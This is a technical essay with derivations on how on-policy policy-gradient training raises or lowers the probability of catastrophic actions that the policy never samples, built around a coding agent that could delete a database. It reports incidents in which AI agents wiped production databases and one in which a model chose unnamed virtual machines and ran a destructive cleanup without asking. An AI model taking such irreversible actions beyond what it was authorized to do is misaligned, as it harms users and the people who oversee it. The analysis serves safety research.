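# What on-policy policy gradients do to actions the policy never samples

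## The problem and the two arguments

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule gives each outcome a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. In *on-policy* training, the trials come from the program's own current behaviour, not from a fixed set of examples. An action that the program never tries during training therefore earns no reward or penalty, but its probability still changes because each adjustment also affects actions other than the ones that prompted it. The dispute is over whether that probability rises or falls, and it matters most when the untried action would be unacceptable even once.

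A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by issuing commands. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose one has only three possible actions: run the tests, edit a configuration file, or delete the database. Its developers first train it on a fixed set of examples in which deletion is the wrong answer, until the probability of deletion is about one in a million. We call this stage *offline suppression*. Deletion is a *catastrophic action*, one so harmful that even a single occurrence is unacceptable. The developers then train the agent on-policy for an ordinary job, getting failing tests to pass, and no reward in this stage is related to protecting databases.

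The example is close to practice. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes GPT-5-Codex, a coding model that the company trained by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks and trained to keep running tests until they passed. Agents have also deleted databases. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the company Replit wiped a live company database during a code freeze, when no changes were supposed to be made. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 destroyed a rental software company's data in April 2026 and caused a 30-hour outage. Live Science reported the founder's account that the agent did this with a single call to the cloud provider. These reports show how much damage such deletions can do, but they don't trace either deletion to a stage of training,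 so they aren't evidence about the mechanism.

### The update

A *policy* is the rule that gives every available action a probability. The *context* is the policy's input at the moment of choice: a state in a game, or the text so far for a language model. A neural network first computes a raw score for each action $a$ in context $x$, the *logit* $z_a(x)$, and the *softmax* function then turns the logits into probabilities:

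$$\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_a(x)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(x)}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training changes. An exponential is never zero, so offline suppression can make deletion very rare but not impossible. The probabilities in a context always sum to one.

The simplest on-policy policy gradient is REINFORCE, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, treats as the classical algorithm of the field. It draws $N$ actions from the current policy and then changes the parameters:

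$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x_i)$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled action $a_i$ more likely, and $\eta$ is the step size. $A_i$ is the *advantage*, which is how much better the outcome was than a baseline, usually an average outcome in the same context. A positive advantage moves the parameters along the gradient, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. Osband (2026) points out in *Delightful Policy Gradient* that the standard method weights each sampled action by its advantage alone, regardless of how likely the action was.

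Much current training of language models computes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same prompt. In GRPO, the best-known method of this kind, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula and notes that when every attempt scores the same, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing. If six of eight attempts pass the tests (reward 1) and two fail (reward 0), the mean is 0.75, and the advantages are about +0.58 for a pass and −1.73 for a failure.

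### Two ways of never being sampled

Even in a context that training visits, deletion may be possible but too rare to be sampled. The chance that $N$ independent draws all miss an action of probability $p$ is $(1-p)^N$. With $p = 10^{-6}$ and $N = 100{,}000$, this is 0.905, so about 90% of such training runs contain no deletion. It takes about 693,000 draws to have a 50% chance of sampling at least one deletion, and about three million to have a 95% chance.

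For example, OpenAI checked its GPT-6 Astra model in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If each task gave the model one opportunity to take an action of probability $10^{-6}$, a check of that size would miss the action about 95% of the time. Over ten million opportunities after release, the model would take it about ten times.

The policy keeps changing while an action goes unsampled. Plyusov and colleagues derived a formula for the probability that a group misses some rare kind of right answer but still produces an update because it contains both right and wrong answers. The same formula works for a rare wrong answer if right and wrong are swapped. With groups of eight, a success rate of one half and a deletion probability of $10^{-6}$, about 99.2% of groups change the policy without containing a deletion.

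An action can also go unsampled because training never reaches the context in which it matters. If no training task includes a live production database, the context in which deletion would be a disaster never comes up. Even if the policy's probability of deletion in that context were one in ten, training would not produce a single example. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) calls such contexts unvisited states and notes that policy gradients carry no direct signal for them. The exact form of the update, given in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2022), multiplies each state's contribution by how often the policy visits that state, so an unvisited state contributes zero. Drawing more samples from the same tasks eventually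 produces rare actions, but it doesn't help if those tasks never reach the state.

In either case, the size of the harm makes no difference. The REINFORCE update sums only over sampled actions, so if no deletion is sampled, the update is the same whether the developers set the reward for deletion at −10 or −1 billion. *Trial without Error* (2017), a paper about human overseers who block an agent's dangerous actions during training, states that ordinary agents avoid catastrophic actions only after trying them, so they cannot learn a task with zero catastrophes.

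The update is correct on average for the contexts that training visits. The exact average weights deletion by its probability times its harm, so a harm of one million at a probability of $10^{-6}$ counts as much as a certain loss of one point. But a training run only estimates that average from samples. At 100,000 draws, about nine runs in ten never sample the deletion and get none of this correction, while the tenth gets it in one or two very large steps. GRPO removes even these large steps, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the penalty. If seven attempts in a group of eight score the same and the eighth deletes the database, the advantage of the deletion is $-\sqrt{7}$, about −2.6, whether the penalty is ten or a billion.

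### The argument that the softmax pushes the action down

Suppose that in some context the agent runs the tests with probability 0.6, edits the configuration file with probability just under 0.4, and deletes the database with probability $10^{-6}$. The agent tries editing, which works, and an update raises its logit by 0.1 while leaving the other two logits unchanged. The new probabilities are 0.576 for running the tests, 0.424 for editing and $0.96\times10^{-6}$ for deletion. Deletion was never sampled, but it lost 4% of its probability because the softmax denominator grew. *Softmax coupling* is the change in an unsampled action's probability that follows only from the probabilities in a context summing to one.

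A four per cent cut to a one-in-a-million probability is small, but training repeats the step thousands of times. As the agent improves, the actions that work take up nearly all the probability, leaving little for the rest. If editing reaches 99.9%, and running the tests and deleting keep their old ratio to each other, the probability of deletion falls below two in a billion. On this view, ordinary training strengthens the safeguard as a side effect, without anyone having to foresee the catastrophe or quantify it.

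A rare action is also slow to become likely again. In Laroche and Tachet des Combes's formula for the softmax, the gradient of an action's probability is multiplied by that probability, so a probability near zero changes only in tiny steps. They consider this a defect because the best action can get stuck near zero too, but the same slowness protects against catastrophic actions.

Some of the best support comes from two teams who were worried about the effect because it can lose rare good solutions. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, analysed a single update and found that when the sampled answers carry positive reward on balance, the logits of unsampled tokens (the word fragments that a language model chooses among) go down. When the reward is negative on balance, those logits are nudged up, so even in a single context they tend to fall but don't always. Plyusov and colleagues showed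 how raising the probability of sampled correct answers can lower the probability of correct answers that the group happened to miss. The same algebra applies when the rare outcome is a disaster instead of a good solution.

In its pure form, the argument assumes a *tabular* policy, which stores a separate adjustable logit for every pair of context and action in a table with one row per context. Updating one row doesn't change any other. A tabular policy therefore protects against deletion only in visited contexts where deletion is rare. The row for an unvisited context never changes, so deletion stays at whatever probability offline suppression left it.

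### The argument that shared parameters can push it up

Unlike a table, which has a separate row for each context, a neural network uses the same parameters to produce the logits in every context. An update that makes an action more likely in one context therefore generally changes the logits in others too, an effect called *cross-context transfer*. To a first approximation, the size of this effect depends on how far the logits in the two contexts rely on the same parameters. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates this relation, which is due to Ren and Sutherland. If there is no overlap, the network behaves like the table.

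Now suppose the training tasks include disposable test databases. Some are corrupted, and the quickest way to get the tests to pass is to delete the database and rebuild it. The agent does this, the tests pass, and it is correctly rewarded because nothing of value was lost. After release, the same agent encounters a production database that is blocking a test run. Much of the input looks familiar, including the error message, the project layout, and the instruction to get the tests passing. If the network represents the two situations similarly, every reward for deleting a test database has also raised the logit for deleting the production one. Raising that logit by 5, with the others fixed, multiplies a small probability by almost 150. Training never includes the production context, so no sample from it can lower the logit again.

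Training can make a policy more destructive even if the reward doesn't favour destructiveness itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simulation in which a trait rose during GRPO training only because it was correlated with the quality that earned the reward. The policy in that simulation was tabular, and a trait that none of its available actions displayed could neither rise nor fall. In principle, this limit doesn't hold when parameters are shared, because a habit of clearing obstacles by force, learned where force was harmless, can spread to contexts in which the policy has never acted.

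Offline suppression is itself stored in shared parameters, and an update for passing tests contains no term that preserves it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) raised an early version of this worry in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They observed that agents tend to return periodically to catastrophic states after forgetting them under a new policy. Their agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions instead of adjusting a policy directly, so the finding applies to policy gradients only by analogy.

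In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a recent incident in which a user authorized the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model could not find those names, picked three other machines without asking, and ran the destructive cleanup on them. OpenAI found that severe actions of this general sort were rare but more frequent than with GPT-5.5, and suspects that the model's greater persistence is part of the cause. The model acted as if permission to delete some machines covered similar ones, which is what the transfer argument would lead one to expect. The incident illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, because the card doesn't compare the probability of that command before and after reinforcement learning.

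Transfer can lower an action's probability as well as raise it. In the case that Zabounidis and colleagues analyse, it lowers it. Their game agents learn in corridors that the command to descend a staircase is useless, and the suppression spreads to the staircase itself, where they need the command. An agent penalized for deleting test databases might likewise become less inclined to delete real ones. For transfer to raise the probability of a catastrophe, the contexts must overlap in the network, and rewarded behaviour in similar contexts must have more influence than penalized behaviour.

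### A safeguard that comes before the training

Developers who install offline suppression first and train on-policy afterwards need to know whether the safeguard they measured is still there at the end. If softmax coupling dominates, the risk has shrunk since the early measurement. If transfer dominates and raises the probability of deletion, the early measurement understates the risk, possibly in the very contexts that training never visited. When that probability is around one in a million, running the agent and waiting for a deletion is impractical. *Forced scoring* takes much less compute. The tester writes out the deletion command and reads off the probability that the model gives it, without sampling anything. This covers only the contexts and commands that the tester thinks to write down.

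Another option is to include the dangerous context in training. *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made mid-task. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. The policy then gets a direct signal in that context, rather than only the side effects of training on other contexts, but someone has to identify the risky context first.

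A good result in one training run does not guarantee a good result in the next. In simulations from *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, twenty runs started from the same policy, balanced between the two best actions, and could end with very different mixes of actions depending on what each run happened to sample early. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced the differences between runs.

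## Theory for a single context: when the softmax lowers an unsampled action and when it raises it

A single update in one context can raise or lower the probability of an unsampled action. Rewarding an action that was already likely lowers that probability, while rewarding a rare action can raise it. One row of a tabular policy is enough to show this, since updates in other contexts don't change that row. Below, $\pi_j$ is the probability of action $j$ in the row.

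### One sampled action

Suppose the policy samples action $a$ with advantage $A$. REINFORCE changes each logit in proportion to the derivative of $\log\pi_a$ with respect to that logit. The derivative is $1-\pi_a$ for $a$ itself and $-\pi_b$ for any other action $b$, so

$$\Delta z_a=\eta A(1-\pi_a),\qquad \Delta z_b=-\eta A\,\pi_b .$$

*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the same pair of equations and points out that the changes to all the logits sum to zero. A reward for $a$ lowers the logit of every other action in proportion to that action's probability, so the logit of a one-in-a-million action falls by only a millionth of $\eta A$.

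The probability of $b$ also depends on the softmax denominator, which contains every logit. For a small step, the log-probability of $b$ changes by the change in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes. That average is $\eta A(\pi_a-\sum_j\pi_j^2)$, which gives

$$\Delta\log\pi_b=-\eta A\Big(\pi_a+\pi_b-\sum_j\pi_j^2\Big).$$

The sum of squares measures how concentrated the policy is. It equals one if the policy always takes the same action and $1/n$ if it chooses evenly among $n$ actions. It is also the average probability of the actions that the policy samples. For a very rare $b$, rewarding $a$ therefore lowers $b$'s probability if $a$'s probability is above this average and raises it if $a$'s is below. Since the sum of squares never exceeds the largest probability in the context, rewarding the most likely action lowers the probability of every other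 action.

In this example, a policy has three actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and it doesn't sample the third. The squared probabilities sum to 0.8182. The table gives the change in the third action's log-probability after one draw.

| Sampled action | Its probability | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9 | −0.092η | +0.092η |
| Two | 0.09 | +0.718η | −0.718η |

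With a step size of 0.1, rewarding action one lowers the third action's probability from 1% to about 0.991%, while rewarding action two instead raises it to about 1.073%. The third action's logit falls by 0.001 in both cases, so the difference comes from the softmax denominator. Rewarding action two lowers the logit of action one, the dominant action, by 0.09, which shrinks the denominator and raises the probability of any action whose logit barely moved.

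This changes the result for the coding agent, which ran the tests about 60% of the time and edited the configuration file about 40% of the time. Deletion lost probability in that example because the calculation raised only the logit for editing. But REINFORCE also changes the other logits. A step that raises the logit for editing by 0.1 lowers the logit for running the tests by 0.1, and the probability of deletion then rises by about 1.5% in relative terms. Once editing becomes more likely than running the tests, such a step lowers the probability of deletion instead.

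The average update over many draws combines these pushes with those from draws in which the policy does take the rare action. Suppose all three actions in the table earn a reward of 1 and there is no baseline. Sampling the third action raises its own log-probability by 1.798η. Weighted by how often each draw occurs, the three changes in its log-probability cancel exactly, as they should when no action is better than another. Yet in the 99% of draws that miss the third action, its log-probability falls by 0.018η on average, so an action can become less likely simply because the policy has not sampled it yet.

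When actions do differ in value, Zabounidis and colleagues show that the average change in an action's logit is proportional to $\pi_b A_b$, its probability times its true advantage, so a catastrophic action's logit falls on average. A share $1-\pi_b$ of this average correction comes from draws that contain $b$, and a share $\pi_b$ comes from the other draws. If $b$ is a deletion with a one-in-a-million probability, draws without a deletion contribute a millionth of the correction. Until the policy samples a deletion, the deletion's probability depends almost entirely on which other actions succeed.

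### What a group baseline changes

In GRPO and similar methods, the advantages within a group sum to zero. Suppose that all $N$ samples come from the same context and that none of them is $b$. Sample $i$ changes the logit of $b$ by $-(\eta/N)A_i\pi_b$. Added over the group, these changes cancel, so the logit of $b$ doesn't move at all. Only the denominator moves its probability:

$$\Delta\log\pi_b=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,\pi_{a_i}.$$

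This is $-\eta$ times the mean of advantage times probability over the samples. It doesn't depend on $b$, so the probabilities of all unsampled actions in the context change by the same factor. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction $q$ of the group succeeds, the mean equals $q(1-q)(\bar p_+ - \bar p_-)$, where $\bar p_+$ and $\bar p_-$ are the average probabilities of the successful and failed samples. Unsampled actions therefore become less likely when the successful samples had the higher average probability, and more likely when the failed samples did.

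Suppose the group contains nine draws of action one and one draw of action two, from the same policy as before. If only action one earns a reward, each draw of action one has an advantage of +0.1, the draw of action two has −0.9, and the third action's log-probability changes by −0.073η. If only action two earns a reward, the change is +0.073η. GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.3, so the changes become −0.243η and +0.243η.

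*Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) derives the same effect for an update that raises one token's logit and lowers another's by the same amount. Every other token then loses probability if the raised token was the more likely of the two, and gains probability if it was the less likely. A GRPO group of two, with one success and one failure, produces the same pattern.

As long as no group contains $b$, the cancellation keeps its logit and the sum of all the other logits fixed, so the probability of $b$ stays exactly proportional to the geometric mean of the other probabilities. That mean is largest when the other actions are equally likely and falls as one of them takes over. When the coding agent goes from 40% editing to 50%, the probability of deletion rises by 2% of its starting value. If editing then rises to 99.9%, deletion falls to about 6.5% of its starting value, or $6.5\times10^{-8}$.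 The earlier estimate of less than two in a billion assumed that the probabilities of running the tests and deleting would keep the same ratio. Under a group baseline the ratio changes, because training lowers the logit for running the tests but not the logit for deletion. The softmax still makes deletion less likely in this example, but the final probability is almost forty times the earlier estimate.

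The risky period comes when the agent's dominant action stops working and a less common one starts to succeed. The policy then moves probability out of the dominant action, and unsampled actions gain a little along with the one that succeeded. Once the new action dominates, further success lowers the probability of the unsampled actions again.

The cancellation is exact only under the conditions stated. With a baseline from a separate value network, the advantages in a group need not sum to zero. If training reuses a group for several steps, GRPO's clipping rule can drop some samples and keep others, which breaks the cancellation. In a language model, attempts at the same prompt also stop sharing a context as soon as their tokens differ.

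### A push that fades as it succeeds

Now suppose that only two actions remain, with $\pi_a=1-\varepsilon$ and $\pi_b=\varepsilon$, and that the policy samples $a$ with a positive advantage. The sum of squares is $1-2\varepsilon+2\varepsilon^2$, so

$$\Delta\log\pi_b=-2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\eta A\approx-2\varepsilon\,\eta A .$$

As $b$ becomes rarer, each success of $a$ lowers the probability of $b$ by a smaller fraction. If $\eta A$ stays at 0.1, halving that probability takes about 500 successes starting from 1% and about five million starting from one in a million.

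In five million draws, the policy would probably sample a one-in-a-million action at least once. From any small $\varepsilon$, we expect $b$ to come up $\ln 2/(2\eta A)$ times while the softmax halves its probability, ignoring how those samples would change the policy. At $\eta A=0.1$ that is about 3.5 times, and the chance that $b$ never comes up is about 3%. So with two actions and ordinary step sizes, the softmax barely changes the probability of an action that training never samples. With a group baseline it doesn't change the probability at all, because the advantages are all zero when every sample in the group is $a$ with the same reward.

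A success of the dominant action $a$ lowers $b$ more when other actions also hold probability. If a third action has probability $\delta$ and $b$'s own probability is negligible, the success changes the log-probability of $b$ by about $-\delta(1-2\delta)\eta A$, however rare $b$ is. This happens because $a$ can still grow by taking probability from the third action, and $b$ shrinks along with the third action. Once $a$ has absorbed that probability, the effect disappears.

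He, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion about GRPO's token updates in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*. The update to a sampled token's logit scales with the advantage and with $1-\pi_a$, which averages to one minus the sum of the squared action probabilities. This average is 0.18 in the three-action example and 0.002 for two actions at 99.9% and 0.1%. Once a policy has settled on one action in a context, it barely changes there, which limits how far success can push down a rare action. In a single context, much of the protection left at the end of training therefore comes from offline suppression at the start.

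### BroRL's mass balance

Liu and colleagues' method, BroRL, trains a language model with 512 attempts per prompt instead of 16. They justify the increase with a theorem about how one update moves probability between right and wrong tokens, including unsampled ones. The theorem treats the vocabulary as the set of actions in a single context. A sampled right token gets the reward $R_c$, a sampled wrong one gets $R_w$, and an unsampled token gets zero. In the simulation, $R_c=1$ and $R_w=-1$.

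The update in the theorem isn't quite REINFORCE. It follows the gradient of reward times probability instead of advantage times log-probability, and this puts an extra factor of $\pi_j$ into each logit change:

$$\Delta z_j=\frac{\eta}{N}\,\pi_j\,(R_j-S_R),\qquad S_R=R_cP_++R_wP_- .$$

Here $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the total probabilities of the right and wrong tokens in the sample, counting each token once, and $S_R$ is the net reward of the batch. For an unsampled token the change is $-(\eta/N)S_R\pi_j$, which has the opposite sign to $S_R$. Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels this change in REINFORCE, but it doesn't here because of the extra factor.

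Let $Q_+$ and $Q_-$ be the total probabilities of all right and all wrong tokens. Let $G_+$ and $G_-$ be the sums of squared probabilities over the sampled right and wrong tokens, and $U_+$ and $U_-$ the same sums over the unsampled ones. The theorem gives the change in the total probability of right tokens:

$$\Delta Q_+=\frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(R_c-S_R)\,Q_-G_++(S_R-R_w)\,Q_+G_-+S_R\,(Q_+U_--Q_-U_+)\Big].$$

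The first two terms are never negative, because raising the sampled right tokens takes probability from the wrong ones, and lowering the sampled wrong tokens moves probability to the right ones. The last term, which contains all the unsampled tokens, can have either sign. When the net reward is positive, every unsampled logit falls. This helps if the unsampled probability is concentrated in wrong tokens and hurts if it is concentrated in right ones. A negative net reward reverses both effects.

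A catastrophic action would count as an unsampled wrong token, and a positive net reward $S_R$ doesn't guarantee that its probability falls, because $S_R$ determines only the direction in which its logit moves. Plyusov and colleagues use the same update to split the change in the probability of unsampled right tokens into a direct drift, which comes from their own logits, and a coupling through the softmax denominator. The same split applies to a single unsampled token, right or wrong. In the three-action example, suppose that ten draws include actions one and two, with action one right and action two wrong. The third action's log-probability falls by about 0.0147η, and the denominator contributes about 17 times as much to the fall as the drift does.

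The two parts can also have opposite effects. Suppose a sample contains one wrong token of probability 0.4 and six right tokens of probability 0.1 each. The net reward is +0.2, so the logits of unsampled tokens fall. But the update lowers the wrong token's contribution to the softmax denominator by more than it raises the right tokens' combined contribution, so the denominator shrinks and a very rare unsampled token gains about $0.144\,\eta/N$ in log-probability. As with REINFORCE, the result depends on whether the update strengthens or weakens the actions that already hold most of the probability.

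Liu and colleagues' case for more attempts depends on how the unsampled sums shrink as the sample grows. A token of probability $p$ adds $p^2$ to one of the sums whenever all $N$ attempts miss it, so its expected contribution is $p^2(1-p)^N$. This expression is largest at $p=2/(N+2)$, which is about 11% for 16 attempts and 0.4% for 512. Moderately rare tokens are therefore the ones that benefit from broader sampling. For a one-in-a-million token, the expected contribution is about $10^{-12}$ in both cases, and going from 16 attempts to 512 reduces it by only 0.05% because even 512 attempts almost always miss the token.

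To test the theorem over more than one step, Liu and colleagues simulated a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct. One correct token started with a logit of 5, the other correct tokens with 3, and the wrong tokens with 0. They ran the simulation for 1,000 steps with between 4 and 51,200 samples per step, and recorded the total probability of the correct tokens, the share of them that had gained probability, and the largest loss for any one of them. Larger samples made the total grow faster and more steadily. With small samples, some correct tokens lost probability even as the total grew, but with very large samples none did. The simulation used AdamW, which rescales each logit's step, so its step sizes don't follow the formula above.

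Plyusov and colleagues reran this simulation with group sizes from 2 to 131,072 and a learning rate ten times higher, and the results were less orderly. The total probability of right tokens grew at every group size, but groups of intermediate size preserved the least of the right tokens' initial probability, measured token by token. Very small groups often contain only right or only wrong answers, in which case there is no update and no right token loses probability. Very large groups sample nearly every right token. Intermediate groups change the policy at almost every step but still miss most of the right tokens, each of which starts with a probability of about $6\times10^{-5}$. Only the largest group size preserved nearly all of the initial probability.

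In these simulations, right tokens that training fails to sample lose probability to the tokens it samples and rewards, as the softmax argument predicts for catastrophic tokens. But neither team tracked individual wrong tokens, and the initial probabilities favour this result. Each ordinary right token starts out about 20 times as likely as a wrong one, so rewards mostly strengthen tokens that are already more likely. A simulation in which the rewarded tokens started out rare would test the other half of the formula.

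### The squeezing effect

In the bottom-right entry of the table above, a rare action, action two, gets an advantage of −1. Action three then loses 0.718η in log-probability, although the policy neither sampled nor penalized it. Action one gains 0.155η in probability, of which 0.147η comes from action two and 0.007η from action three. Penalizing one unlikely action thus also moves probability from another unlikely action to the dominant one.

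Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They used it to explain a puzzle in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the answers come from a fixed dataset and training runs for too long, even the preferred answers become less likely. Ren and Sutherland traced the lost probability to the output that was already the most likely.

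The proof uses a simple classifier with fixed input features and a softmax output, and it holds for steps of any size. The penalized output always loses probability, and the most likely of the other outputs always gains some. What happens to the rest depends on the starting distribution. If all outputs are equally likely, the lost probability spreads evenly over the others, so an unsampled output rises. If the distribution is slightly uneven, the less likely outputs tend to fall. If one output has nearly all the probability, all the others fall. The effect is stronger when the penalized output starts out less likely. The single-draw formula has the same pattern, since for a negative advantage an unsampled action $b$ falls exactly when $\pi_a+\pi_b$ is smaller than the sum of the squared probabilities.

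The effect is easy to miss in the equations for the logits, because a penalty raises the logits of all the alternatives, in proportion to their current probabilities. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves this for language-model reinforcement learning, and notes that the top candidate gets the largest increase unless it is the penalized token. The rare alternatives lose probability even though their logits rise, because the top candidate's logit rises by far more and the denominator grows. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. It describes the result as an irreversible collapse into low entropy (a policy with little randomness left), but a formula for one step can't establish that the collapse is irreversible.

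*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) illustrates the effect with a simulated vocabulary of 50 tokens. When the initial distribution had a strong peak, a penalty raised the probability of the most likely token and lowered the others, regardless of which tokens were correct. Squeezing therefore reduces the risk from every rare command in the context when the dominant command is harmless, but it makes a dangerous dominant command more likely.

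Ren and Sutherland expected the effect to be weaker in on-policy training than in training on fixed data, because the policy usually samples outputs it considers likely. The example supports this. One penalty on action two lowers the third action by 0.718η, but the policy samples action two in only 9% of draws, so the average contribution per draw is 0.065η. A fixed dataset, by contrast, can keep presenting the same deletion command as a wrong answer long after the model has almost stopped producing it. If training directly lowers the command's log-probability each time, the squeezing is strongest once the command is already unlikely. In the deletion context, this would also push down other unlikely commands, including destructive ones that the dataset never mentions.

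Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extended the underlying analysis to GRPO, and Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argued that squeezing is what limits exploration in reinforcement learning for language models. Huo and colleagues' proof contains a sign error. They lower the logit of one unlikely token, leave the others unchanged, and conclude that nearly every other token loses probability. But lowering one logit shrinks the softmax denominator, so the probabilities of all the other tokens rise by the same factor. Squeezing requires the rest of the gradient, which raises the leading token's logit. Ren and Sutherland's proof uses the full gradient, so it still establishes the effect.

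Huo and colleagues' experiments are suggestive at best. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math with GRPO and measured Pass@128, the share of problems for which at least one of 128 answers is right. With 3,000 training questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell on four of five mathematics competitions, in one case from 40% to 23%, while the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose on all five. Each competition has only 30 problems, so each problem counts for more than three percentage points. Huo and colleagues suspect that the smaller model started with a more sharply peaked distribution, which would make squeezing worse, but they didn't test this.

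When the models always chose the likeliest next token, the average log-probability of their answers on the 2024 American AIME competition was −124.3 before training and −122.4 after GRPO, so the model had become slightly more confident. On the 2025 competition, the average rose from −120.7 to −115.0. Squeezing would produce a rise like this, but so would rewarding answers that are already likely, and this measurement can't separate the two effects.

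The proposed remedy, also called SPS, alternates GRPO with a stage that trains the model to imitate some of its own earlier attempts, mainly those to which it assigned low probability. On the 2024 problems, this brought the average log-probability back to −124.3. For 2025, the paper lists the same figure for SPS as for GRPO, to seven decimal places, which may be a copying mistake and in any case shows no benefit.

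The imitation stage matters for catastrophic actions because the attempts it selects include failed ones. Imitating a rare attempt works like giving it a positive advantage, which also raises other rare actions when the context has a dominant action, as the +0.718η in the table illustrates. Huo and colleagues used a learning rate a thousand times smaller for this stage than for GRPO, so each of these increases would be small. But they counteract squeezing, so a method that preserves rare good solutions this way also restores some of the probability that rare catastrophic actions lost to squeezing.

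## Theory for long training: convergence theorems, entropy bonuses, KL penalties and optimizers

A training run makes thousands or millions of updates, so small changes to a rare action's probability can add up, cancel or fade away. For a tabular policy in one context, short calculations and a few convergence theorems tell us much about which of these happens. Language-model training often adds an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, and a KL penalty for drifting from an earlier model. It also usually uses an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step. All three can change the result.

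### How fast a rare action decays

Suppose that each update uses the exact gradient, which averages over every action the policy might take. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write the change in each logit as

$$\Delta z_j=\eta\,\pi_j\,(r_j-\bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. With two actions, let $b$ earn $\Delta$ less than $a$. The logit of $b$ then falls by $\eta\Delta\pi_b(1-\pi_b)$ and the logit of $a$ rises by the same amount. When $b$ is rare, its log-probability falls by about $2\eta\Delta\pi_b$ per step, which means that the reciprocal of its probability grows at a constant rate:

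$$\frac{1}{\pi_b(t)}\approx\frac{1}{\pi_b(0)}+2\eta\Delta\,t .$$

If $\pi_b$ starts at one in a million, with $\eta=0.1$ and $\Delta=1$, its reciprocal grows by 0.2 per step, so the first halving takes five million steps and the next takes ten million. An action that starts at 1% takes only 4,500 steps to fall to 0.1%. After a long enough run, the starting point stops mattering and $\pi_b$ is close to $1/(2\eta\Delta t)$. Mei and colleagues proved that this $1/t$ rate holds for any number of actions, and that plain softmax policy gradient can't beat it by more than a constant factor.

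The exact gradient is computed without sampling, but in practice a policy on this curve learns to avoid $b$ by taking it. Summing $\pi_b$ over the steps gives the expected number of times the policy takes $b$, $\ln(1+2\eta\Delta\pi_b(0)\,t)/(2\eta\Delta)$. In the example, the expected number of deletions is 3.5 by the time $\pi_b$ first halves, 5.5 after ten million steps and about 27 after a billion.

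With $\Delta$ at one million, the exact gradient halves the probability of a deletion in five steps, but the larger penalty still has no effect on a run that never samples a deletion.

In such a run, a group baseline keeps the probability of deletion proportional to the geometric mean of the ordinary actions' probabilities. Suppose editing earns the coding agent a reward 1 higher than running the tests does. The probability of running the tests then decays like $1/t$, so the probability of deletion decays like $1/\sqrt t$. At $\eta=0.1$, editing takes about 5,000 average steps to go from 40% to 99.9%, which leaves deletion at $6.5\times10^{-8}$. Each further halving of deletion's probability multiplies the total number of steps by four, so the next one comes at about 20,000 steps. With $m$ ordinary actions, the probability of deletion decays like $t^{-(m-1)/m}$, which gets closer to $1/t$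 as $m$ grows.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Real training uses samples, which makes the form of the update matter a great deal. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) studies a single context in which every action earns a fixed positive reward and the algorithm uses no baseline. One of the methods it covers is the natural policy gradient, which corrects the step for the shape of the softmax. The sampled version of this method raises the logit of the sampled action $a$ by $\eta r_a/\pi_a$ and leaves all other logits unchanged.

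The unsampled actions still lose probability quickly through the softmax denominator, and this softmax coupling is at its strongest here. If $a$ earns 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the probability of a one-in-a-million alternative halves about every seven draws. Its expected number of occurrences over unlimited training is only about $10^{-5}$, so it appears in only about one run in 95,000.

Settling on one action protects against a catastrophe only if that action is harmless. Mei and colleagues proved that the policy has a positive chance of committing to any action, including the worst. Suppose that a deletion has a probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 0.001, which is positive but far below the reward for any other action. Because the update divides by $\pi_a$, a single sample raises the deletion's logit by 100, and the policy does almost nothing else from then on.

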